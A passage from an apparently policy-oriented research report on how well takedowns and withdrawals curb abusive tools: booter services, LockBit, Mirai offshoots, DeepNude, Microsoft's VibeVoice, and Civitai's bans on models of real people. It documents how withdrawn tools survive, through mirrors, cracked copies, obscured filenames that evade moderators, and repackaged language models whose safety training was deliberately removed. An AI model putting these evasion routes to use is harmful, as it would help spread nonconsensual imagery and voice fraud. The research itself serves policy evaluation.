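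Webstresser was the biggest booter of its time and supplied attacks to smaller ones, several of which disappeared when police shut it down. Attacks still recovered after three weeks. Attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146%, which the researchers attribute to revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the takedown. The December 2018 seizures closed two of the three leading booters and left the third with about 60% of the market. Attacks began to grow again in March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

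The most interesting result came from an advertising campaign rather than a takedown. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency paid Google to show adverts to people in Britain who searched for booters, telling them that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. In 2017, attacks on British addresses grew by 3.2 points per period on an index that starts at 100, and attacks on American ones by 5.3. During the campaign, American growth rose to 6.8, while British growth stopped (−0.1) and resumed only a couple of months after the adverts ended. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

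Attackers and victims often live in the same country, so a campaign aimed at British customers could plausibly protect British victims. But one campaign in one country is weak evidence, and Vu and colleagues note that later campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. If the adverts worked, they worked on newcomers, because people who already used a booter had no need to search for one, and the number of attacks stopped growing but did not fall. The simple model predicts this pattern for friction.

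Police now use the two methods together. In April 2026 they seized another 53 domains and arrested four people. Paganini (2026), in *Operation PowerOFF*, reports that databases from the investigation held more than three million user accounts. The U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* describes a new round of search adverts bought by American and Dutch agencies. According to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026), the authorities also had more than 100 web addresses removed from search results and posted warnings on the blockchains customers use to pay.

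These announcements give the number of domains and accounts but not of attacks, so the effect of the April round is unknown. At least one old name, NightmareStresser, outlasted it. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that American authorities seized the booter on 15 September 2026, almost four years after they first took a domain connected with it. By then it was advertising itself as the longest-running service of its kind.

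### LockBit after Operation Cronos

Booters are easy to replace, but LockBit was a much larger business with a reputation to lose. Police took over its systems in February 2024 in Operation Cronos, 17 months after its builder became public. The National Crime Agency, which led the operation, obtained the system affiliates used to build attacks, the site where LockBit published stolen files, the source code, and information on 194 affiliates.

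The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reported the first results that May. Average monthly LockBit attacks in the UK had fallen by 73%, and the number of active affiliates was down to 69. The remaining attacks seemed to come from less skilled affiliates and did less damage. The agency also held more than 2,500 decryption keys and was offering them to victims.

The 194 affiliates are all those whom investigators identified as users up to February 2024, including 46 who had never built an attack, while the 69 are only those active in the following months. The real decline in active affiliates was therefore probably smaller than the drop from 194 to 69. The agency was also judging its own operation, although outside figures show a decline too. Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* counted 154 victims on LockBit's new site between late February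 and 16 May 2024, against 268 in the same period of 2023. At least 48 of the 154 were repeats from before the operation, and excluding them makes the fall about 60% rather than 43%. Some of the rest were victims of other gangs.

LockBit was already declining before the police acted. Trend Micro's *LockBit Attempts to Stay Afloat With a New Version*, written with the National Crime Agency, reports that the group's share of ransomware attacks had been shrinking for two years. LockBit had posted invented victims, failed to publish data it had threatened to release, and taken days or weeks to answer its affiliates. In January 2024 two leading criminal forums banned its spokesman after a dispute over payment. Some affiliates would probably have left anyway, so the police operation does not explain the whole decline.

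LockBit came back much reduced. Its software was still good enough to use, but most of its experienced people had gone. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) examines a database that an intruder stole from the group's new management system and published in May 2025. The database covers December 2024 to April 2025 and lists 75 users. LockBit had labelled 62 of them "newbie", and the researchers could link only about seven, by their usernames, to the system that police had seized. By then the group was recruiting beginners through a low-tier programme that cost $777 to join. The paper also cites an estimate that LockBit's revenue had fallen by almost 80%.

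These figures don't cover the leaked builder, because the National Crime Agency counted attacks that people built through LockBit's own service, which outsiders with the builder didn't need. In 2023, Trend Micro found one group using a leaked LockBit program together with password-stealing software, and another impersonating LockBit with a similar site for stolen files. Kaspersky was still describing attacks with the builder in 2024. Police could shut LockBit's affiliates out of its systems in one night, much as a company can switch off a hosted model, but they could not reach the leaked copies.

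*Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, distinguishes an operation's effect on its target from its effect on the criminal trade as a whole. Almost all the evidence on Cronos concerns its effect on its target, LockBit. Some affiliates who left LockBit may have stopped attacking people and others may have joined a competitor, but LockBit's numbers would fall by the same amount either way.

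*What To Do Against Ransomware?*, a broader comparison by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, suggests that LockBit's partial survival is common. The researchers collected data on 12,250 victims that 134 ransomware groups had named on their websites between February 2020 and March 2024. Of 17 groups that were active when the authorities acted against them, eight continued, seven stopped and two changed their names. Those that continued usually had fewer victims afterwards. Groups most often stopped after the authorities seized the server hosting their site for stolen files, although nine of the 13 experts interviewed had expected such seizures to be only symbolic.

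Seven closures out of 17 may overstate the effect of police action, because some of the seven would have closed anyway. Ransomware groups seldom last long, and Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that the average strain in 2022 survived 70 days. Their data also end two weeks after Operation Cronos began, too early to assess its effect on LockBit.

### Mirai's authors and Aisuru

Police caught Mirai's creators quickly. Paras Jha and Josiah White ran a company that sold protection against flooding attacks on servers for the game Minecraft, and they attacked such servers themselves to win customers. They brought in Dalton Norman to help build the botnet. *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a history by Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed devices, dates the FBI investigation that identified them to December 2016 and January 2017. All three pleaded guilty.

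In September 2018 a court sentenced each of them to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service, and ordered them to pay $127,000 in compensation. The sentences were light by American standards because the men had used their skills to help investigators identify other suspects and to help companies counter new attacks. A court later sentenced one of them to six months of home confinement and ordered him to pay $8.6 million for attacks on Rutgers University.

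The arrests did nothing about the code, which dozens of rival botnets were already using. According to Collier and colleagues, the code's author apparently released it because he feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy. He gave other reasons when he posted it, but if fear of arrest contributed, police pressure helped cause the leak that made the arrests much less useful.

The 40% fall in attacks around the time of the Mirai sentences is hard to attribute to the loss of Mirai's creators, who had been out of business for well over a year. The honeypots record only reflection attacks, so they would miss the traffic that Mirai's devices send straight to the victim. Publicity about the sentences may have frightened booter customers, but Collier and colleagues warn that other events were disrupting the market at the time.

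On 19 March 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had taken down the control servers of Mirai's offshoots Aisuru and Kimwolf and two other botnets. Censys tracked Aisuru's servers through ThreatFox, a public database where security researchers report malicious addresses. Only 9% of the reported servers stayed active after the takedown, but within four months the total number of reported servers had more than doubled from its level before the takedown.

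Both numbers may be misleading. Operators change servers often, and Censys does not say how many would have disappeared over the same weeks without the takedown. A famous takedown also encourages people to look for the botnet and report it, so reports can grow faster than the botnet. Censys itself treats its figure as a sign of direction, not a precise count. Even so, an operator who can rent new servers has lost little if the hijacked devices remain vulnerable.

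After the Kimwolf takedown, the botnet's servers went quiet and its record-breaking attacks slowed. But Nokia, a network company that took part in the operation, reported that Kimwolf had split into more than 20 competing botnets. The number of devices taking part in attacks on a given day rose from about one million to between eight and nine million. Kimwolf spreads through Android devices that leave a remote-control feature open to the internet. Censys found that the number of exposed devices fell just after the takedown, then returned to nearly its level of a year before. Canadian police arrested a man in May on suspicion of running Kimwolf, but the arrest, like the takedown, will not secure those devices.

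### What a withdrawal has in common with a takedown

Takedowns had the longest-lasting effects where many criminals depended on the same service. HackForums was the meeting place for the whole booter trade, and the effects of its closure lasted longer than those of seizing 49 individual domains. LockBit's affiliates likewise relied on one system to build attacks and negotiate with victims. A developer can similarly cut off a hosted service, but has much less control over a program people can download. The program's official page may still matter as the place where newcomers find the tool and advice on using it, as HackForums was for booters.

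Distrust also did lasting damage to booters. When a booter returned with the same service, most customers stayed away, perhaps because they suspected a trap or feared losing their money again. The National Crime Agency's fake booters encouraged that suspicion. They received only about 7,000 visits and faded within a week or so, but members of HackForums were soon warning one another about them. Vu and colleagues found more talk of arrest there than five years earlier, and almost nobody still thought booters were legal. *Taking Down Booters*, the researchers' summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, calls such doubts a powerful deterrent in a market that depends on seeming low-risk.

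A withdrawal creates less distrust of this kind. A booter's customer must trust the operator every month with his payment and a record of his crimes. Someone who downloads a copy of a withdrawn tool has to trust the source only once, and can then use the file without telling anyone. He may worry that a stranger's copy contains malware, but he has no reason to think the police are running it.

A developer who withdraws a tool and stops working on it takes his skill out of use as surely as an arrest would, without the risk that he panics and releases the code. But people who have copied his work can carry on, as those who copied Mirai did. Withdrawal also doesn't deter people who keep using the tool, since nothing happens to them if they ignore it.

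Repeated takedowns have a mixed record. Meurs and colleagues recommend frequent small operations over a single large one, but the second round against booters achieved much less than the first. Nearly half of the booters in the first round gave up and none did in the second, presumably because the operators who were easily discouraged had already left. Those who stayed had learned to prepare. Vu and colleagues suspect it would take more rounds to wear them down, but think this would be worth doing if it limited booters to a few skilled people, when now any teenager can buy access, and kept booters disrupted over the school holidays.

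A developer can delete his own download page only once, but he can keep asking other sites to remove copies and keep warning people who search for the tool. In Britain, warnings to people searching for booters seem to have worked for about as long as they were funded.

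## What happened when AI developers withdrew their own tools?

Two withdrawals of generative AI tools left enough evidence to examine closely. In June 2019 an anonymous programmer withdrew DeepNude, an app that faked nude photographs of women. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew much of VibeVoice, a speech model that can imitate a real person's voice. Both developers acted within days, but people had already saved copies.

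### DeepNude

DeepNude turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in about 30 seconds on an ordinary computer. It did not work on men. Its maker, who called himself Alberto, used pix2pix, an open-source method for turning one image into another, and trained the program on more than 10,000 nude photographs. Motherboard's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman With a Single Click*, the article that made the app famous, reported that anyone could install it, at a time when making a fake video took expertise and an expensive graphics card. The free version covered each picture with a large watermark, while the $50 version added only a small stamp reading "FAKE".

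Alberto opened his website on 23 June 2019, Motherboard published its article on 26 June, and he withdrew the app on 27 June. Tardáguila (2019), writing for the journalism institute Poynter, estimated that the app was available for about four days. It may have been available for longer, because The Next Web (2019) dated the launch to March. Alberto also wrote that he had expected "a few sales every month", which would fit an earlier launch. Perhaps he sold the app quietly before he opened the June website. Either way, few people seem to have had it before the article.

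Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019), in *The State of Deepfakes*, report DeepNude's own figures for June of 545,162 visits and 95,464 active users, and think most of this activity came in the 24 hours after the article. The site crashed under the load. It is unclear how many people got a working copy, because the 2019 report doesn't define an active user, and a year later three of its four authors gave the figure as 95,000 downloads.

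The day before he withdrew the app, Alberto defended it to Motherboard, saying that people could do the same in Photoshop after a few hours of tutorials and that if he didn't make such an app, someone else would within a year. He then withdrew it, saying that "the probability that people will misuse it is too high". According to the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*, he promised refunds and no further versions, withdrew everyone's right to use the program, and asked people who had it not to share it. In the statement quoted by Cole (2019), in *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline*, he acknowledged that "surely some copies of DeepNude will be shared on the web ..."

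Alberto had one technical way to stop new users. The app was a small download that fetched its 2.1 GB trained model from a rented server the first time someone ran it, so shutting down the server made the download useless on its own. But anyone who had already run the app still had the whole model, because Alberto had designed it to work offline. The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019) found that the copies on file-sharing networks included the model, so the shutdown did not affect them.

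Some copies of DeepNude were better than the original. Programmers had fixed bugs in a program known for crashing, removed the watermarks, and cracked the paid version so that it was free to use. Other copies contained malware, which may have put some people off. The Register saw one chat server devoted to DeepNude with more than 20,000 members, and the company running the chat service closed another such server.

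Alberto also undid much of his own withdrawal. *Import AI 154*, a newsletter about AI research, reports that he published the app's code on GitHub a couple of days after taking the app down (Clark, 2019). He reasoned that others had already replicated the app so widely that there was no point in keeping the code private. He underestimated how much the code would still help them. At least one of the unofficial versions on GitHub was, by its makers' own description, an unfinished reconstruction reverse-engineered from the finished program. Alberto released only the core algorithm, without the user interface, but that saved other programmers the hardest part of the work. Then on 19 July he sold the DeepNude licence to an anonymous buyer for $30,000.

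DeepNude's developer might have done neither if he had kept selling the app. A developer selling a $50 product has a reason to keep its code secret, and he loses that reason when he stops selling. Mirai's author also published his code as he left the business. Crackers would have reverse-engineered DeepNude anyway, so the withdrawal did not cause the escape, but it may well have made the escaped code more useful.

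Harin (2019) reports in *GitHub Bans Copies Of DeepNude, The App Used To Undresses Women* that GitHub began removing DeepNude projects in July, including Alberto's own. GitHub told Motherboard that it acted on abuse reports and did not search for such projects itself. Quartz reported that copies had reappeared or survived on the site by October, and an American campaign group complained about DeepNude code there as late as 2023.

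### Services that followed DeepNude

By September 2019, two new websites were selling what they called an improved DeepNude. They charged from $1 for a single photograph to $20 for a month of unlimited use, while the original had cost $50. If the tool had become harder to get after the withdrawal, a picture without a large watermark should have cost more. The lower price doesn't prove that the withdrawal made matters worse, since competition tends to bring prices down, but it is evidence that any shortage did not last.

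The best-documented successor was a bot on the messaging service Telegram that sent back a fake nude when a user uploaded a photograph. It opened on 11 July 2019, two weeks after the withdrawal. Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli (2020) judged in *Automating Image Abuse*, a report for the company Sensity, that the bot probably ran on an open-source version of DeepNude. They did not say which version, so it may have used the code that Alberto published, someone else's reconstruction, or a mixture.

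The bot was easier to use than the app because it ran on its owner's servers and a customer needed only a phone. It was free, but users could pay to remove the watermark and skip the queue, at about $1.50 for 12 credits. Its main channel had 9,088 members in the first monthly count after it opened and 45,615 by the end of July 2020. In a poll of more than 7,200 users, 70% were in Russia or other former Soviet countries, and the bot was advertised on VK, Russia's largest social network. Nobody recorded where DeepNude's users lived, but the bot probably reached many people who had never tried to get the app.

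By then, two of the channels around the bot had published 104,852 of its pictures, nearly three times as many as three months earlier. Ajder and colleagues treat this as an estimate of the number of women targeted. Some women may appear more than once, but the count leaves out pictures that users kept to themselves, so the true number is probably higher. In another poll, 70% of users said they mainly targeted private individuals and 16% said celebrities. Some of the pictures seemed to show children.

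These are some of the only figures for victims of any successor to a withdrawn AI tool, but they don't measure the withdrawal's effect. There is no comparable count for Alberto's app, and we don't know how many of these women the bot's users would have targeted anyway, with the original app or a different one. One operator with a server turned DeepNude's code into something that a person with no skill could use from a phone, and the figures show that its use spread beyond a few enthusiasts.

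Because the operator had turned the code into a hosted service, Telegram could have closed the bot immediately, which nobody could do with a program on 95,000 computers. Ajder and colleagues reported the bot to Telegram and VK, but neither had replied by publication.

DeepNude's share of the harm shrank as other tools improved. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces the later surge in fake sexual images mainly to Stable Diffusion, a general image model that Stability AI released in August 2022, and to the tools people built around it. The paper cites a count of 34 providers of fake intimate images whose websites drew more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023, about 44 times DeepNude's visits in its most famous month. By 2026, such sites paid commissions to people who brought in customers, according to *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026)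 by ISD, a research organisation that studies online harms. ISD also found that users often posted the pictures publicly to humiliate the target and attract other users.

Alberto's claim that somebody else would have built such an app within a year is only partly convincing. The evidence from 2019 doesn't support it, because the rivals that appeared within days had copied him. By late 2022, though, it was clear that somebody else would eventually have built one. His app may have brought the harm forward by up to three years, which would have mattered to the women in those 104,852 pictures.

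### VibeVoice

Microsoft's researchers published VibeVoice on 25 August 2025. It could turn a written script into up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers, and it could copy a voice from a recording. Microsoft released the code and the weights of a small version, then a larger version a day later. The code carried the MIT licence, which allows anyone to copy, change and redistribute it.

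Microsoft took the project offline on 4 September, ten days after the first release, and restored the GitHub page the next day without the code. In a notice still posted on Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company wrote that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It did not say what they had done, how many cases it had found or how it found them. A reasonable guess is that people had cloned voices without permission, since the same page warns of impersonation and fraud.

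Microsoft first said it had disabled the project until it was confident that nobody could use it outside its intended scope. It later changed the notice to say that it had removed the speech code. The change was sensible, because a developer can't meet the original condition once strangers have the weights.

The withdrawal was also incomplete, because Microsoft removed the code, the larger model and the online demonstration but not the smaller model. Microsoft's Hugging Face page still listed the smaller model a week after the closure, and the files offered there in 2026 were the ones it had originally uploaded. Microsoft may have expected that removing the code would be enough, since weights are of little use without code to run them, but that would have worked only if nobody else had the code.

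Volunteers published a copy of VibeVoice's code on the day Microsoft removed its own, which the MIT licence allowed. They then added programs for further training, which Microsoft had not published, so users could adapt the model to a new language or voice. They also added an option to turn off voice cloning. The larger model remained available too. The keeper of one mirror reports that somebody copied it the day before the removal, and that it still has the spoken disclaimer and watermark Microsoft built in.

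PowerShell Empire survived in much the same way, because people with lawful uses for it wanted it to continue. Most VibeVoice users presumably make podcasts or audiobooks. Their contributions also keep the code usable for impostors, though they have no reason to feel they are doing anything wrong. DeepNude had no comparable group of respectable users, yet it spread just as readily.

Microsoft brought VibeVoice back in December 2025 as a smaller model that speaks in real time. To reduce the risk of deepfakes, the model reads text only in voices that Microsoft has prepared in advance, and anyone who needs a custom voice has to ask the company's researchers. The volunteers added the new model to their copy a day later, with a note that it could not clone voices. Microsoft had removed that ability from the model itself, so the restriction is in every copy, like the flaw in Hidden Tear.

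Download figures give a rough idea of later use. Hugging Face shows downloads over about the last month. It showed 255,000 for the small original model on 11 September 2025, and Microsoft's listing showed 35,100 on 28 July 2026, a fall of 86%. The fall can't be attributed to the withdrawal, because Microsoft never removed this model from its page, and interest in open models usually fades after an early surge. The restricted real-time model had 649,000 downloads on that day in July, more than 18 times as many. It is smaller and faster, which would attract many users whether or not they were interested in cloning.

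The comparison still suggests that a developer can satisfy much of the demand for a withdrawn tool with a safer substitute. Users who move from a seized booter to another one undermine the police's work, but some users of the withdrawn tool may have moved to Microsoft's safer substitute. The people who moved were probably harmless, though, since a model that can't copy a target's voice is useless to an impostor. The figures also leave out the volunteers' copies and the larger model, where an impostor would be likely to go.

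### Removals with less evidence

In August 2024, Runway, an American company that had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, reportedly deleted the image model from its Hugging Face page, for reasons that remain unclear. By then, almost two years after its release, the model had become a standard part of other people's software. Kamachee and colleagues found that people were still making sexual images with the 1.x family in late 2025. On the largest community site for sharing such models, 37,075 of the models derived from that family carried tags for sexual content. Because this total accumulates over time, many of these models probably date from before the deletion. The total therefore shows how far the model had already spread, but is almost no help in estimating how many people took it up afterwards.

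Microsoft reportedly withdrew a language model, WizardLM-2, within about a day of publishing it in April 2024 because its researchers had skipped a required safety test. If so, Microsoft withdrew the model to finish its own checks rather than in response to misuse. People had copied the model before Microsoft removed it.

Two removals reported in 2026 also concern Microsoft, and the evidence for both is weak. Daily News' *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, an item on an anonymous site, reports that an image model the company had released under the MIT licence disappeared. Versions that other people had converted for home computers remained available. Startup Fortune's *Microsoft Lens AI Model Vanishes from Hugging Face* concerns another image model, which users of an online forum spotted on Microsoft's page shortly before it vanished. Microsoft had never announced it,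 so somebody may have uploaded it by mistake. Neither account suggests that misuse was the reason, so neither removal is evidence of how well withdrawal works against misuse.

The Lens case shows that a developer can't count on removing a model quietly. Startup Fortune observes that developers now treat a removal as a signal and note the model's name, its owner and the timing.

### Did publicity raise demand?

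News stories about a withdrawal often mention that copies exist. For example, AFP's *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019) quoted a victims' group warning that people would keep using the app because it was already "out there".

In the starting case of the earlier simple model, a rise of a quarter in the number of people looking for the tool was enough to cancel the benefit. More generally, let φ again be the share of them whom friction stops, and s the share of those stopped who find a substitute. If publicity raises the number looking by a proportion g, the withdrawal produces more new users than it prevents when:

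g > φ(1 − s) / (1 − φ(1 − s))

If friction stops only a fifth of the people looking for the tool, instead of half, the rise in their number that would cancel the benefit of withdrawal drops from 25% to about 9%. If friction stops half and nobody finds a substitute, the number looking would have to double. A highly publicized withdrawal is therefore riskiest when the tool has already spread widely, because too little friction remains to offset even a modest rise in interest.

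DeepNude was probably in that position. Copies were easy to find in the first weeks, and the program ran on an ordinary computer, so φ would have been low for determined users. But most of the known surge in demand came before the withdrawal. The people who crashed the website had read about the app while it was still on sale, and Alberto gave the unexpected traffic as one of his reasons for closing. If he had kept selling the app, he would have served them as soon as his servers recovered.

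The coverage that followed may have brought in others. The Register described chat servers, video tutorials and cracked copies that all appeared after the app had gone, but people who had read Motherboard's article would have gone looking for them anyway. The article and the withdrawal came only a day apart, so their effects are hard to separate. Daily records of internet searches might separate them if interest fell back and then rose again on 28 June, but none of the accounts of the case used them.

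Publicity also led people to work against the app. GitHub removed copies after journalists and users drew attention to them, and the chat company closed a server after Motherboard reported it. A silent withdrawal would have attracted fewer curious readers, and probably put less pressure on the companies hosting the copies.

VibeVoice is a slightly better test, since Microsoft gave its reason in a few lines on the project's page. But the volunteers posted their copy the same day, before Microsoft had published any explanation. They were responding to the code's disappearance, which Microsoft could not have hidden from existing users. The 255,000 downloads in the following week's listing cover days before and after the closure, so they can't show whether the news led more people to download the model that remained.

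Press attention to a dangerous tool can create users, as the rush on DeepNude showed. There is no proof in either case that the withdrawal itself created users, and most of the damage in DeepNude's case came the day before the withdrawal.

### Users and victims that nobody counted

People found surviving copies in every case where they looked, which were DeepNude, VibeVoice and, on weaker evidence, Mage-Flow. But journalists and volunteers write about tools that people still want, so these cases are skewed toward tools that were likely to be copied. An unpopular tool that its developer withdrew would have attracted no mirrors and no article, so it would be missing from the record.

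The published figures don't show whether use or harm fell after either withdrawal. For DeepNude, they cover visits before the withdrawal, then members and pictures for a different service afterward. For VibeVoice, they cover downloads of the one model that Microsoft did not remove. Nobody published a count of fake nudes or cloned voices from either tool before the developer acted, so no later count can show a change.

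It is just as hard to tell whether an individual victim's picture was made before or after the withdrawal. In July 2019 a Singapore newspaper reported that Rose, 27, had found a fake nude of herself on a sex forum. Tardáguila linked the picture to DeepNude and described her as one of dozens who might find themselves in the same situation. Rose's case came to light after the withdrawal, but the picture may have been made when the app was still on sale. Even if it was made later, the person who made it could have used a copy he already had, which the withdrawal did not affect.

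Microsoft could have gathered better evidence on VibeVoice because of the watermark. If the company can detect the watermark, it could have searched public recordings for it and compared the weeks before and after 4 September. This would miss private recordings and those from which someone had removed the watermark. It would also depend on Microsoft deciding to look, and a company that has just withdrawn a tool has little to gain from publishing how many people still use it.

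## What happens when hosting sites remove models or shut down?

A developer can withdraw only its own tools, but a hosting site can remove thousands of other people's models under a single rule. Civitai, the most active site for sharing specialised image models, did this in 2025. Researchers have since collected far more data than anyone did after DeepNude or VibeVoice, counting image models that survive on other sites, repackaged copies of language models, and fake sexual images posted after a large site closed. The count of posts comes closest to measuring harm but is the hardest to interpret.

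### Civitai changes its rules

Until 2025 Civitai allowed adapters that imitate real people, as long as the pictures advertising them on the site were not sexual. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found 34,439 models there tagged "Celebrity", downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. They also manually checked 15,349 of the more popular models from two widely used families. Of these, 1,884 models on Civitai imitated real people, compared with 197 on Hugging Face. A ban on Civitai would therefore affect most of the publicly available models of this kind.

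On 23 April 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models depicting incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that the site also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped its makers from earning money from it, but did not yet ban it. Civitai still lost its card processor, and card payments stopped on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

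That month Civitai banned models of real people altogether, partly because of new American and European rules. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would seriously hamper the making of fake sexual images, at least for a time. A second host temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same financial pressure. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* described creators as running out of easy places to publish.

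### How many removed image models survive?

Wang and colleagues made the broadest count of harmful image models, using data from eight sharing sites up to the end of May 2026. They searched for 99 keywords from the sites' own rules and collected the models returned. They then used GPT-5 to judge from each model's description whether its maker advertised a use that at least one of the sites prohibits or restricts. Two experts checked a sample of 500 and found that 90% of GPT-5's classifications were correct.

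This definition of harm is broad. Sexual or nude content accounts for 75.74% of the 23,947 models, and Civitai's rules permit the largest category, sexualised poses and props. Only 935 models, about 4%, imitate real people.

The study's abstract reports that, of 23,947 models, 40.76% were mirrored on other sites and 11.99% were still accessible after a ban. These figures are easy to misread because Wang and colleagues counted every listing separately, so a model on Civitai and its entry on another site count as two models. The 40.76% consists of 9,760 listings whose own pages describe them as mirrors, and 8,318 of these are on one archive site that lists only models from elsewhere. On the other seven sites, 1,442 of 15,629 listings (9%) were labeled as mirrors. The 40.76% figure is therefore high mostly because it includes the archive, and it doesn't give the chance that a particular model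 has a copy somewhere. It also misses any copies that weren't labeled as mirrors.

The 11.99% is 997 of the archive's 8,318 listings, and those 997 are about 4% of all the models in the study. All of them came from Civitai, which no longer had them, and they make up 17% of the archive's 5,728 listings from that site. Wang and colleagues call these models banned, although uploaders can also delete their own pages.

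These percentages don't measure how often bans fail. To measure that, a researcher would have to list everything a host had removed and then look for each item elsewhere.

The archive also doesn't link directly to a copy of every model it lists. Of its listings, 5,764 had at least one direct link to a file, and the other 31% only pointed to pages on other sites. The researchers traced files from 2,099 listings to Hugging Face, where they found 3,820 files in 942 repositories (project folders) belonging to only 424 accounts. Four in five of these repositories had no description or an empty one. Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports to find models that break its rules, and users are unlikely to report a file if nothing indicates what it does.

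Wang and colleagues also tested how much specialised models add to the general models they are built from. They made images with 170 of the specialised models, and another AI system scored the images for harmfulness from 1 to 5. For the kinds of harm that each model advertised, the specialised models averaged 3.42 and the general models 3.07. Someone who loses a specialised model can therefore still do much of the same with its base model. However, the score does not measure resemblance to a particular person, which is the main thing an adapter of a real person provides.

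### Did developers move, or did someone copy their work?

The archive grew suddenly just after Civitai first changed its rules. In the study, 62% of the listings from April 2025 were on the archive, and 79% of those had appeared on 24 April, the day after the announcement. Given the 451 new uploads to Civitai that month, that works out to more than 570 new archive listings in a day. Uploads to Civitai hardly changed, with 446 in May. Wang and colleagues describe this as a migration and suggest that the new rules may have influenced where developers chose to publish.

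The study's data fit copying better than developers moving to another site. Developers who had moved would have stopped uploading to Civitai, and there is no sign that they did. Many developers acting separately would also be unlikely to add hundreds of listings on one day, whereas one person with a script could easily do so. Developers do sometimes link to another site that hosts their models, but only 8.74% of the models in the study had such a link in their descriptions.

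The new rules may still have prompted the copying, because they gave anyone who wanted to preserve Civitai's models a good reason to copy them in bulk immediately. But a routine import that happened to run that day would have left the same trace. It would help to know whether the models copied on 24 April were mainly the kinds Civitai had just banned or a cross-section of the site.

The steady number of uploads is weaker evidence than it looks. The April rules banned a few narrow categories, so most of the counted models were unaffected. The researchers also found models by searching the sites, so a model uploaded in spring 2025 that Civitai later deleted would probably be missing from both months. The two numbers show that makers of permitted sexual content stayed, but they provide little evidence about the people whose models Civitai no longer allowed.

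The difference between moving and copying matters for new models. A developer who moves will publish his next model on the new site, where the old host's rules do not apply. Copying a collection preserves only the models already in it. If developers continue to publish new ones on Civitai, its rules continue to affect what they offer.

### The models of real people

Civitai's ban on models of real people allows a rough estimate of how many deleted models remain available elsewhere. Wagner and Cetinic collected data on Civitai's models before the ban for *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). They gave a journalist a list of the models of real people that Civitai had deleted, at least 50,000 of them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of these, or about 10%, had reappeared on Hugging Face.

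An organised group of volunteers had copied the models. They began in early May, when Civitai first indicated that it would have to change its rules, and worked faster once it announced the ban. Civitai had also promised the original uploaders a short period before it removed their models, which gave collectors more time. By July hundreds of people had joined the volunteers' chat channel, and some were sharing software that copied models in batches. Announcing a removal in advance is fair to legitimate users, but it also lets everyone else know which models to save.

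The 10% is a minimum, because volunteers were still uploading when the article appeared and it counted copies on only one host. Wagner and Cetinic also point out that people may still have the models on their own computers or share them in private channels. If volunteers saved the popular models first, a tenth of the files may satisfy much more than a tenth of the demand. In the data that Hawkins and colleagues collected, the 100 most downloaded celebrity models were only 0.3% of the models but accounted for 1.4 million downloads, nearly 10% of the total.

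Even so, the copies were harder to find than the originals. Uploaders gave them meaningless names, apparently to hide their purpose. This made the files harder for moderators to recognise, but it also meant that a search of Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them, so newcomers had to learn that a separate index existed.

Hugging Face could have done more about these models. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that a few accounts had uploaded much of the material. After Transformer's reporters sent the company links to the models they had reviewed, it removed some but left the accounts in place. The researchers' list included a hash for every deleted model, so Hugging Face could in principle have searched its files for exact copies without waiting for reports.

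In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched the main hosts for terms that often advertise such models. The results suggested that the sites, especially Civitai, still listed many of them, though a search result doesn't prove what a model can do. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes a study by the non-profit AI Forensics that found tools on Hugging Face that could make sexual images of real people.

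*It Takes a Forum* nevertheless presents Civitai's ban as proof that a host can act effectively and that researchers can measure the result. Over 165 days between June and November 2025, members of the 4chan community it studied publicly shared 156 adapters imitating 141 female celebrities, or about 29 a month. People had uploaded almost 2,400 celebrity models to Civitai in December 2024 alone. Forum members also exchanged files privately, and other sites may have received new models, so supply did not necessarily fall by 99%. But the difference suggests that saving old models was much easier than replacing the site where people published new ones.

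The ban on adapters of real people probably helped celebrities most. *From Celebrities to Anyone* collected 24,105 fake sexual images and videos posted on one 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026. The adapters shared there overwhelmingly imitated famous women, but 55.8% of the images and videos showed people who were not celebrities. A user who wants to humiliate a classmate can use a single photograph and a general model, which the ban does not cover.

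Earlier studies had found that only 4.7% of targets were not celebrities. Some of the difference arises because those studies concentrated on a site that allowed only celebrity targets. Still, a growing group of victims may have been harmed by models other than the ones Civitai deleted.

### Why repackaged language models persist

Language models spread differently from adapters, because most people cannot run the original files and need repackaged copies. A 10a Labs survey of Hugging Face counted 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately undone their safety training, and 8,164 repackaged copies, or about 2.4 for each original.

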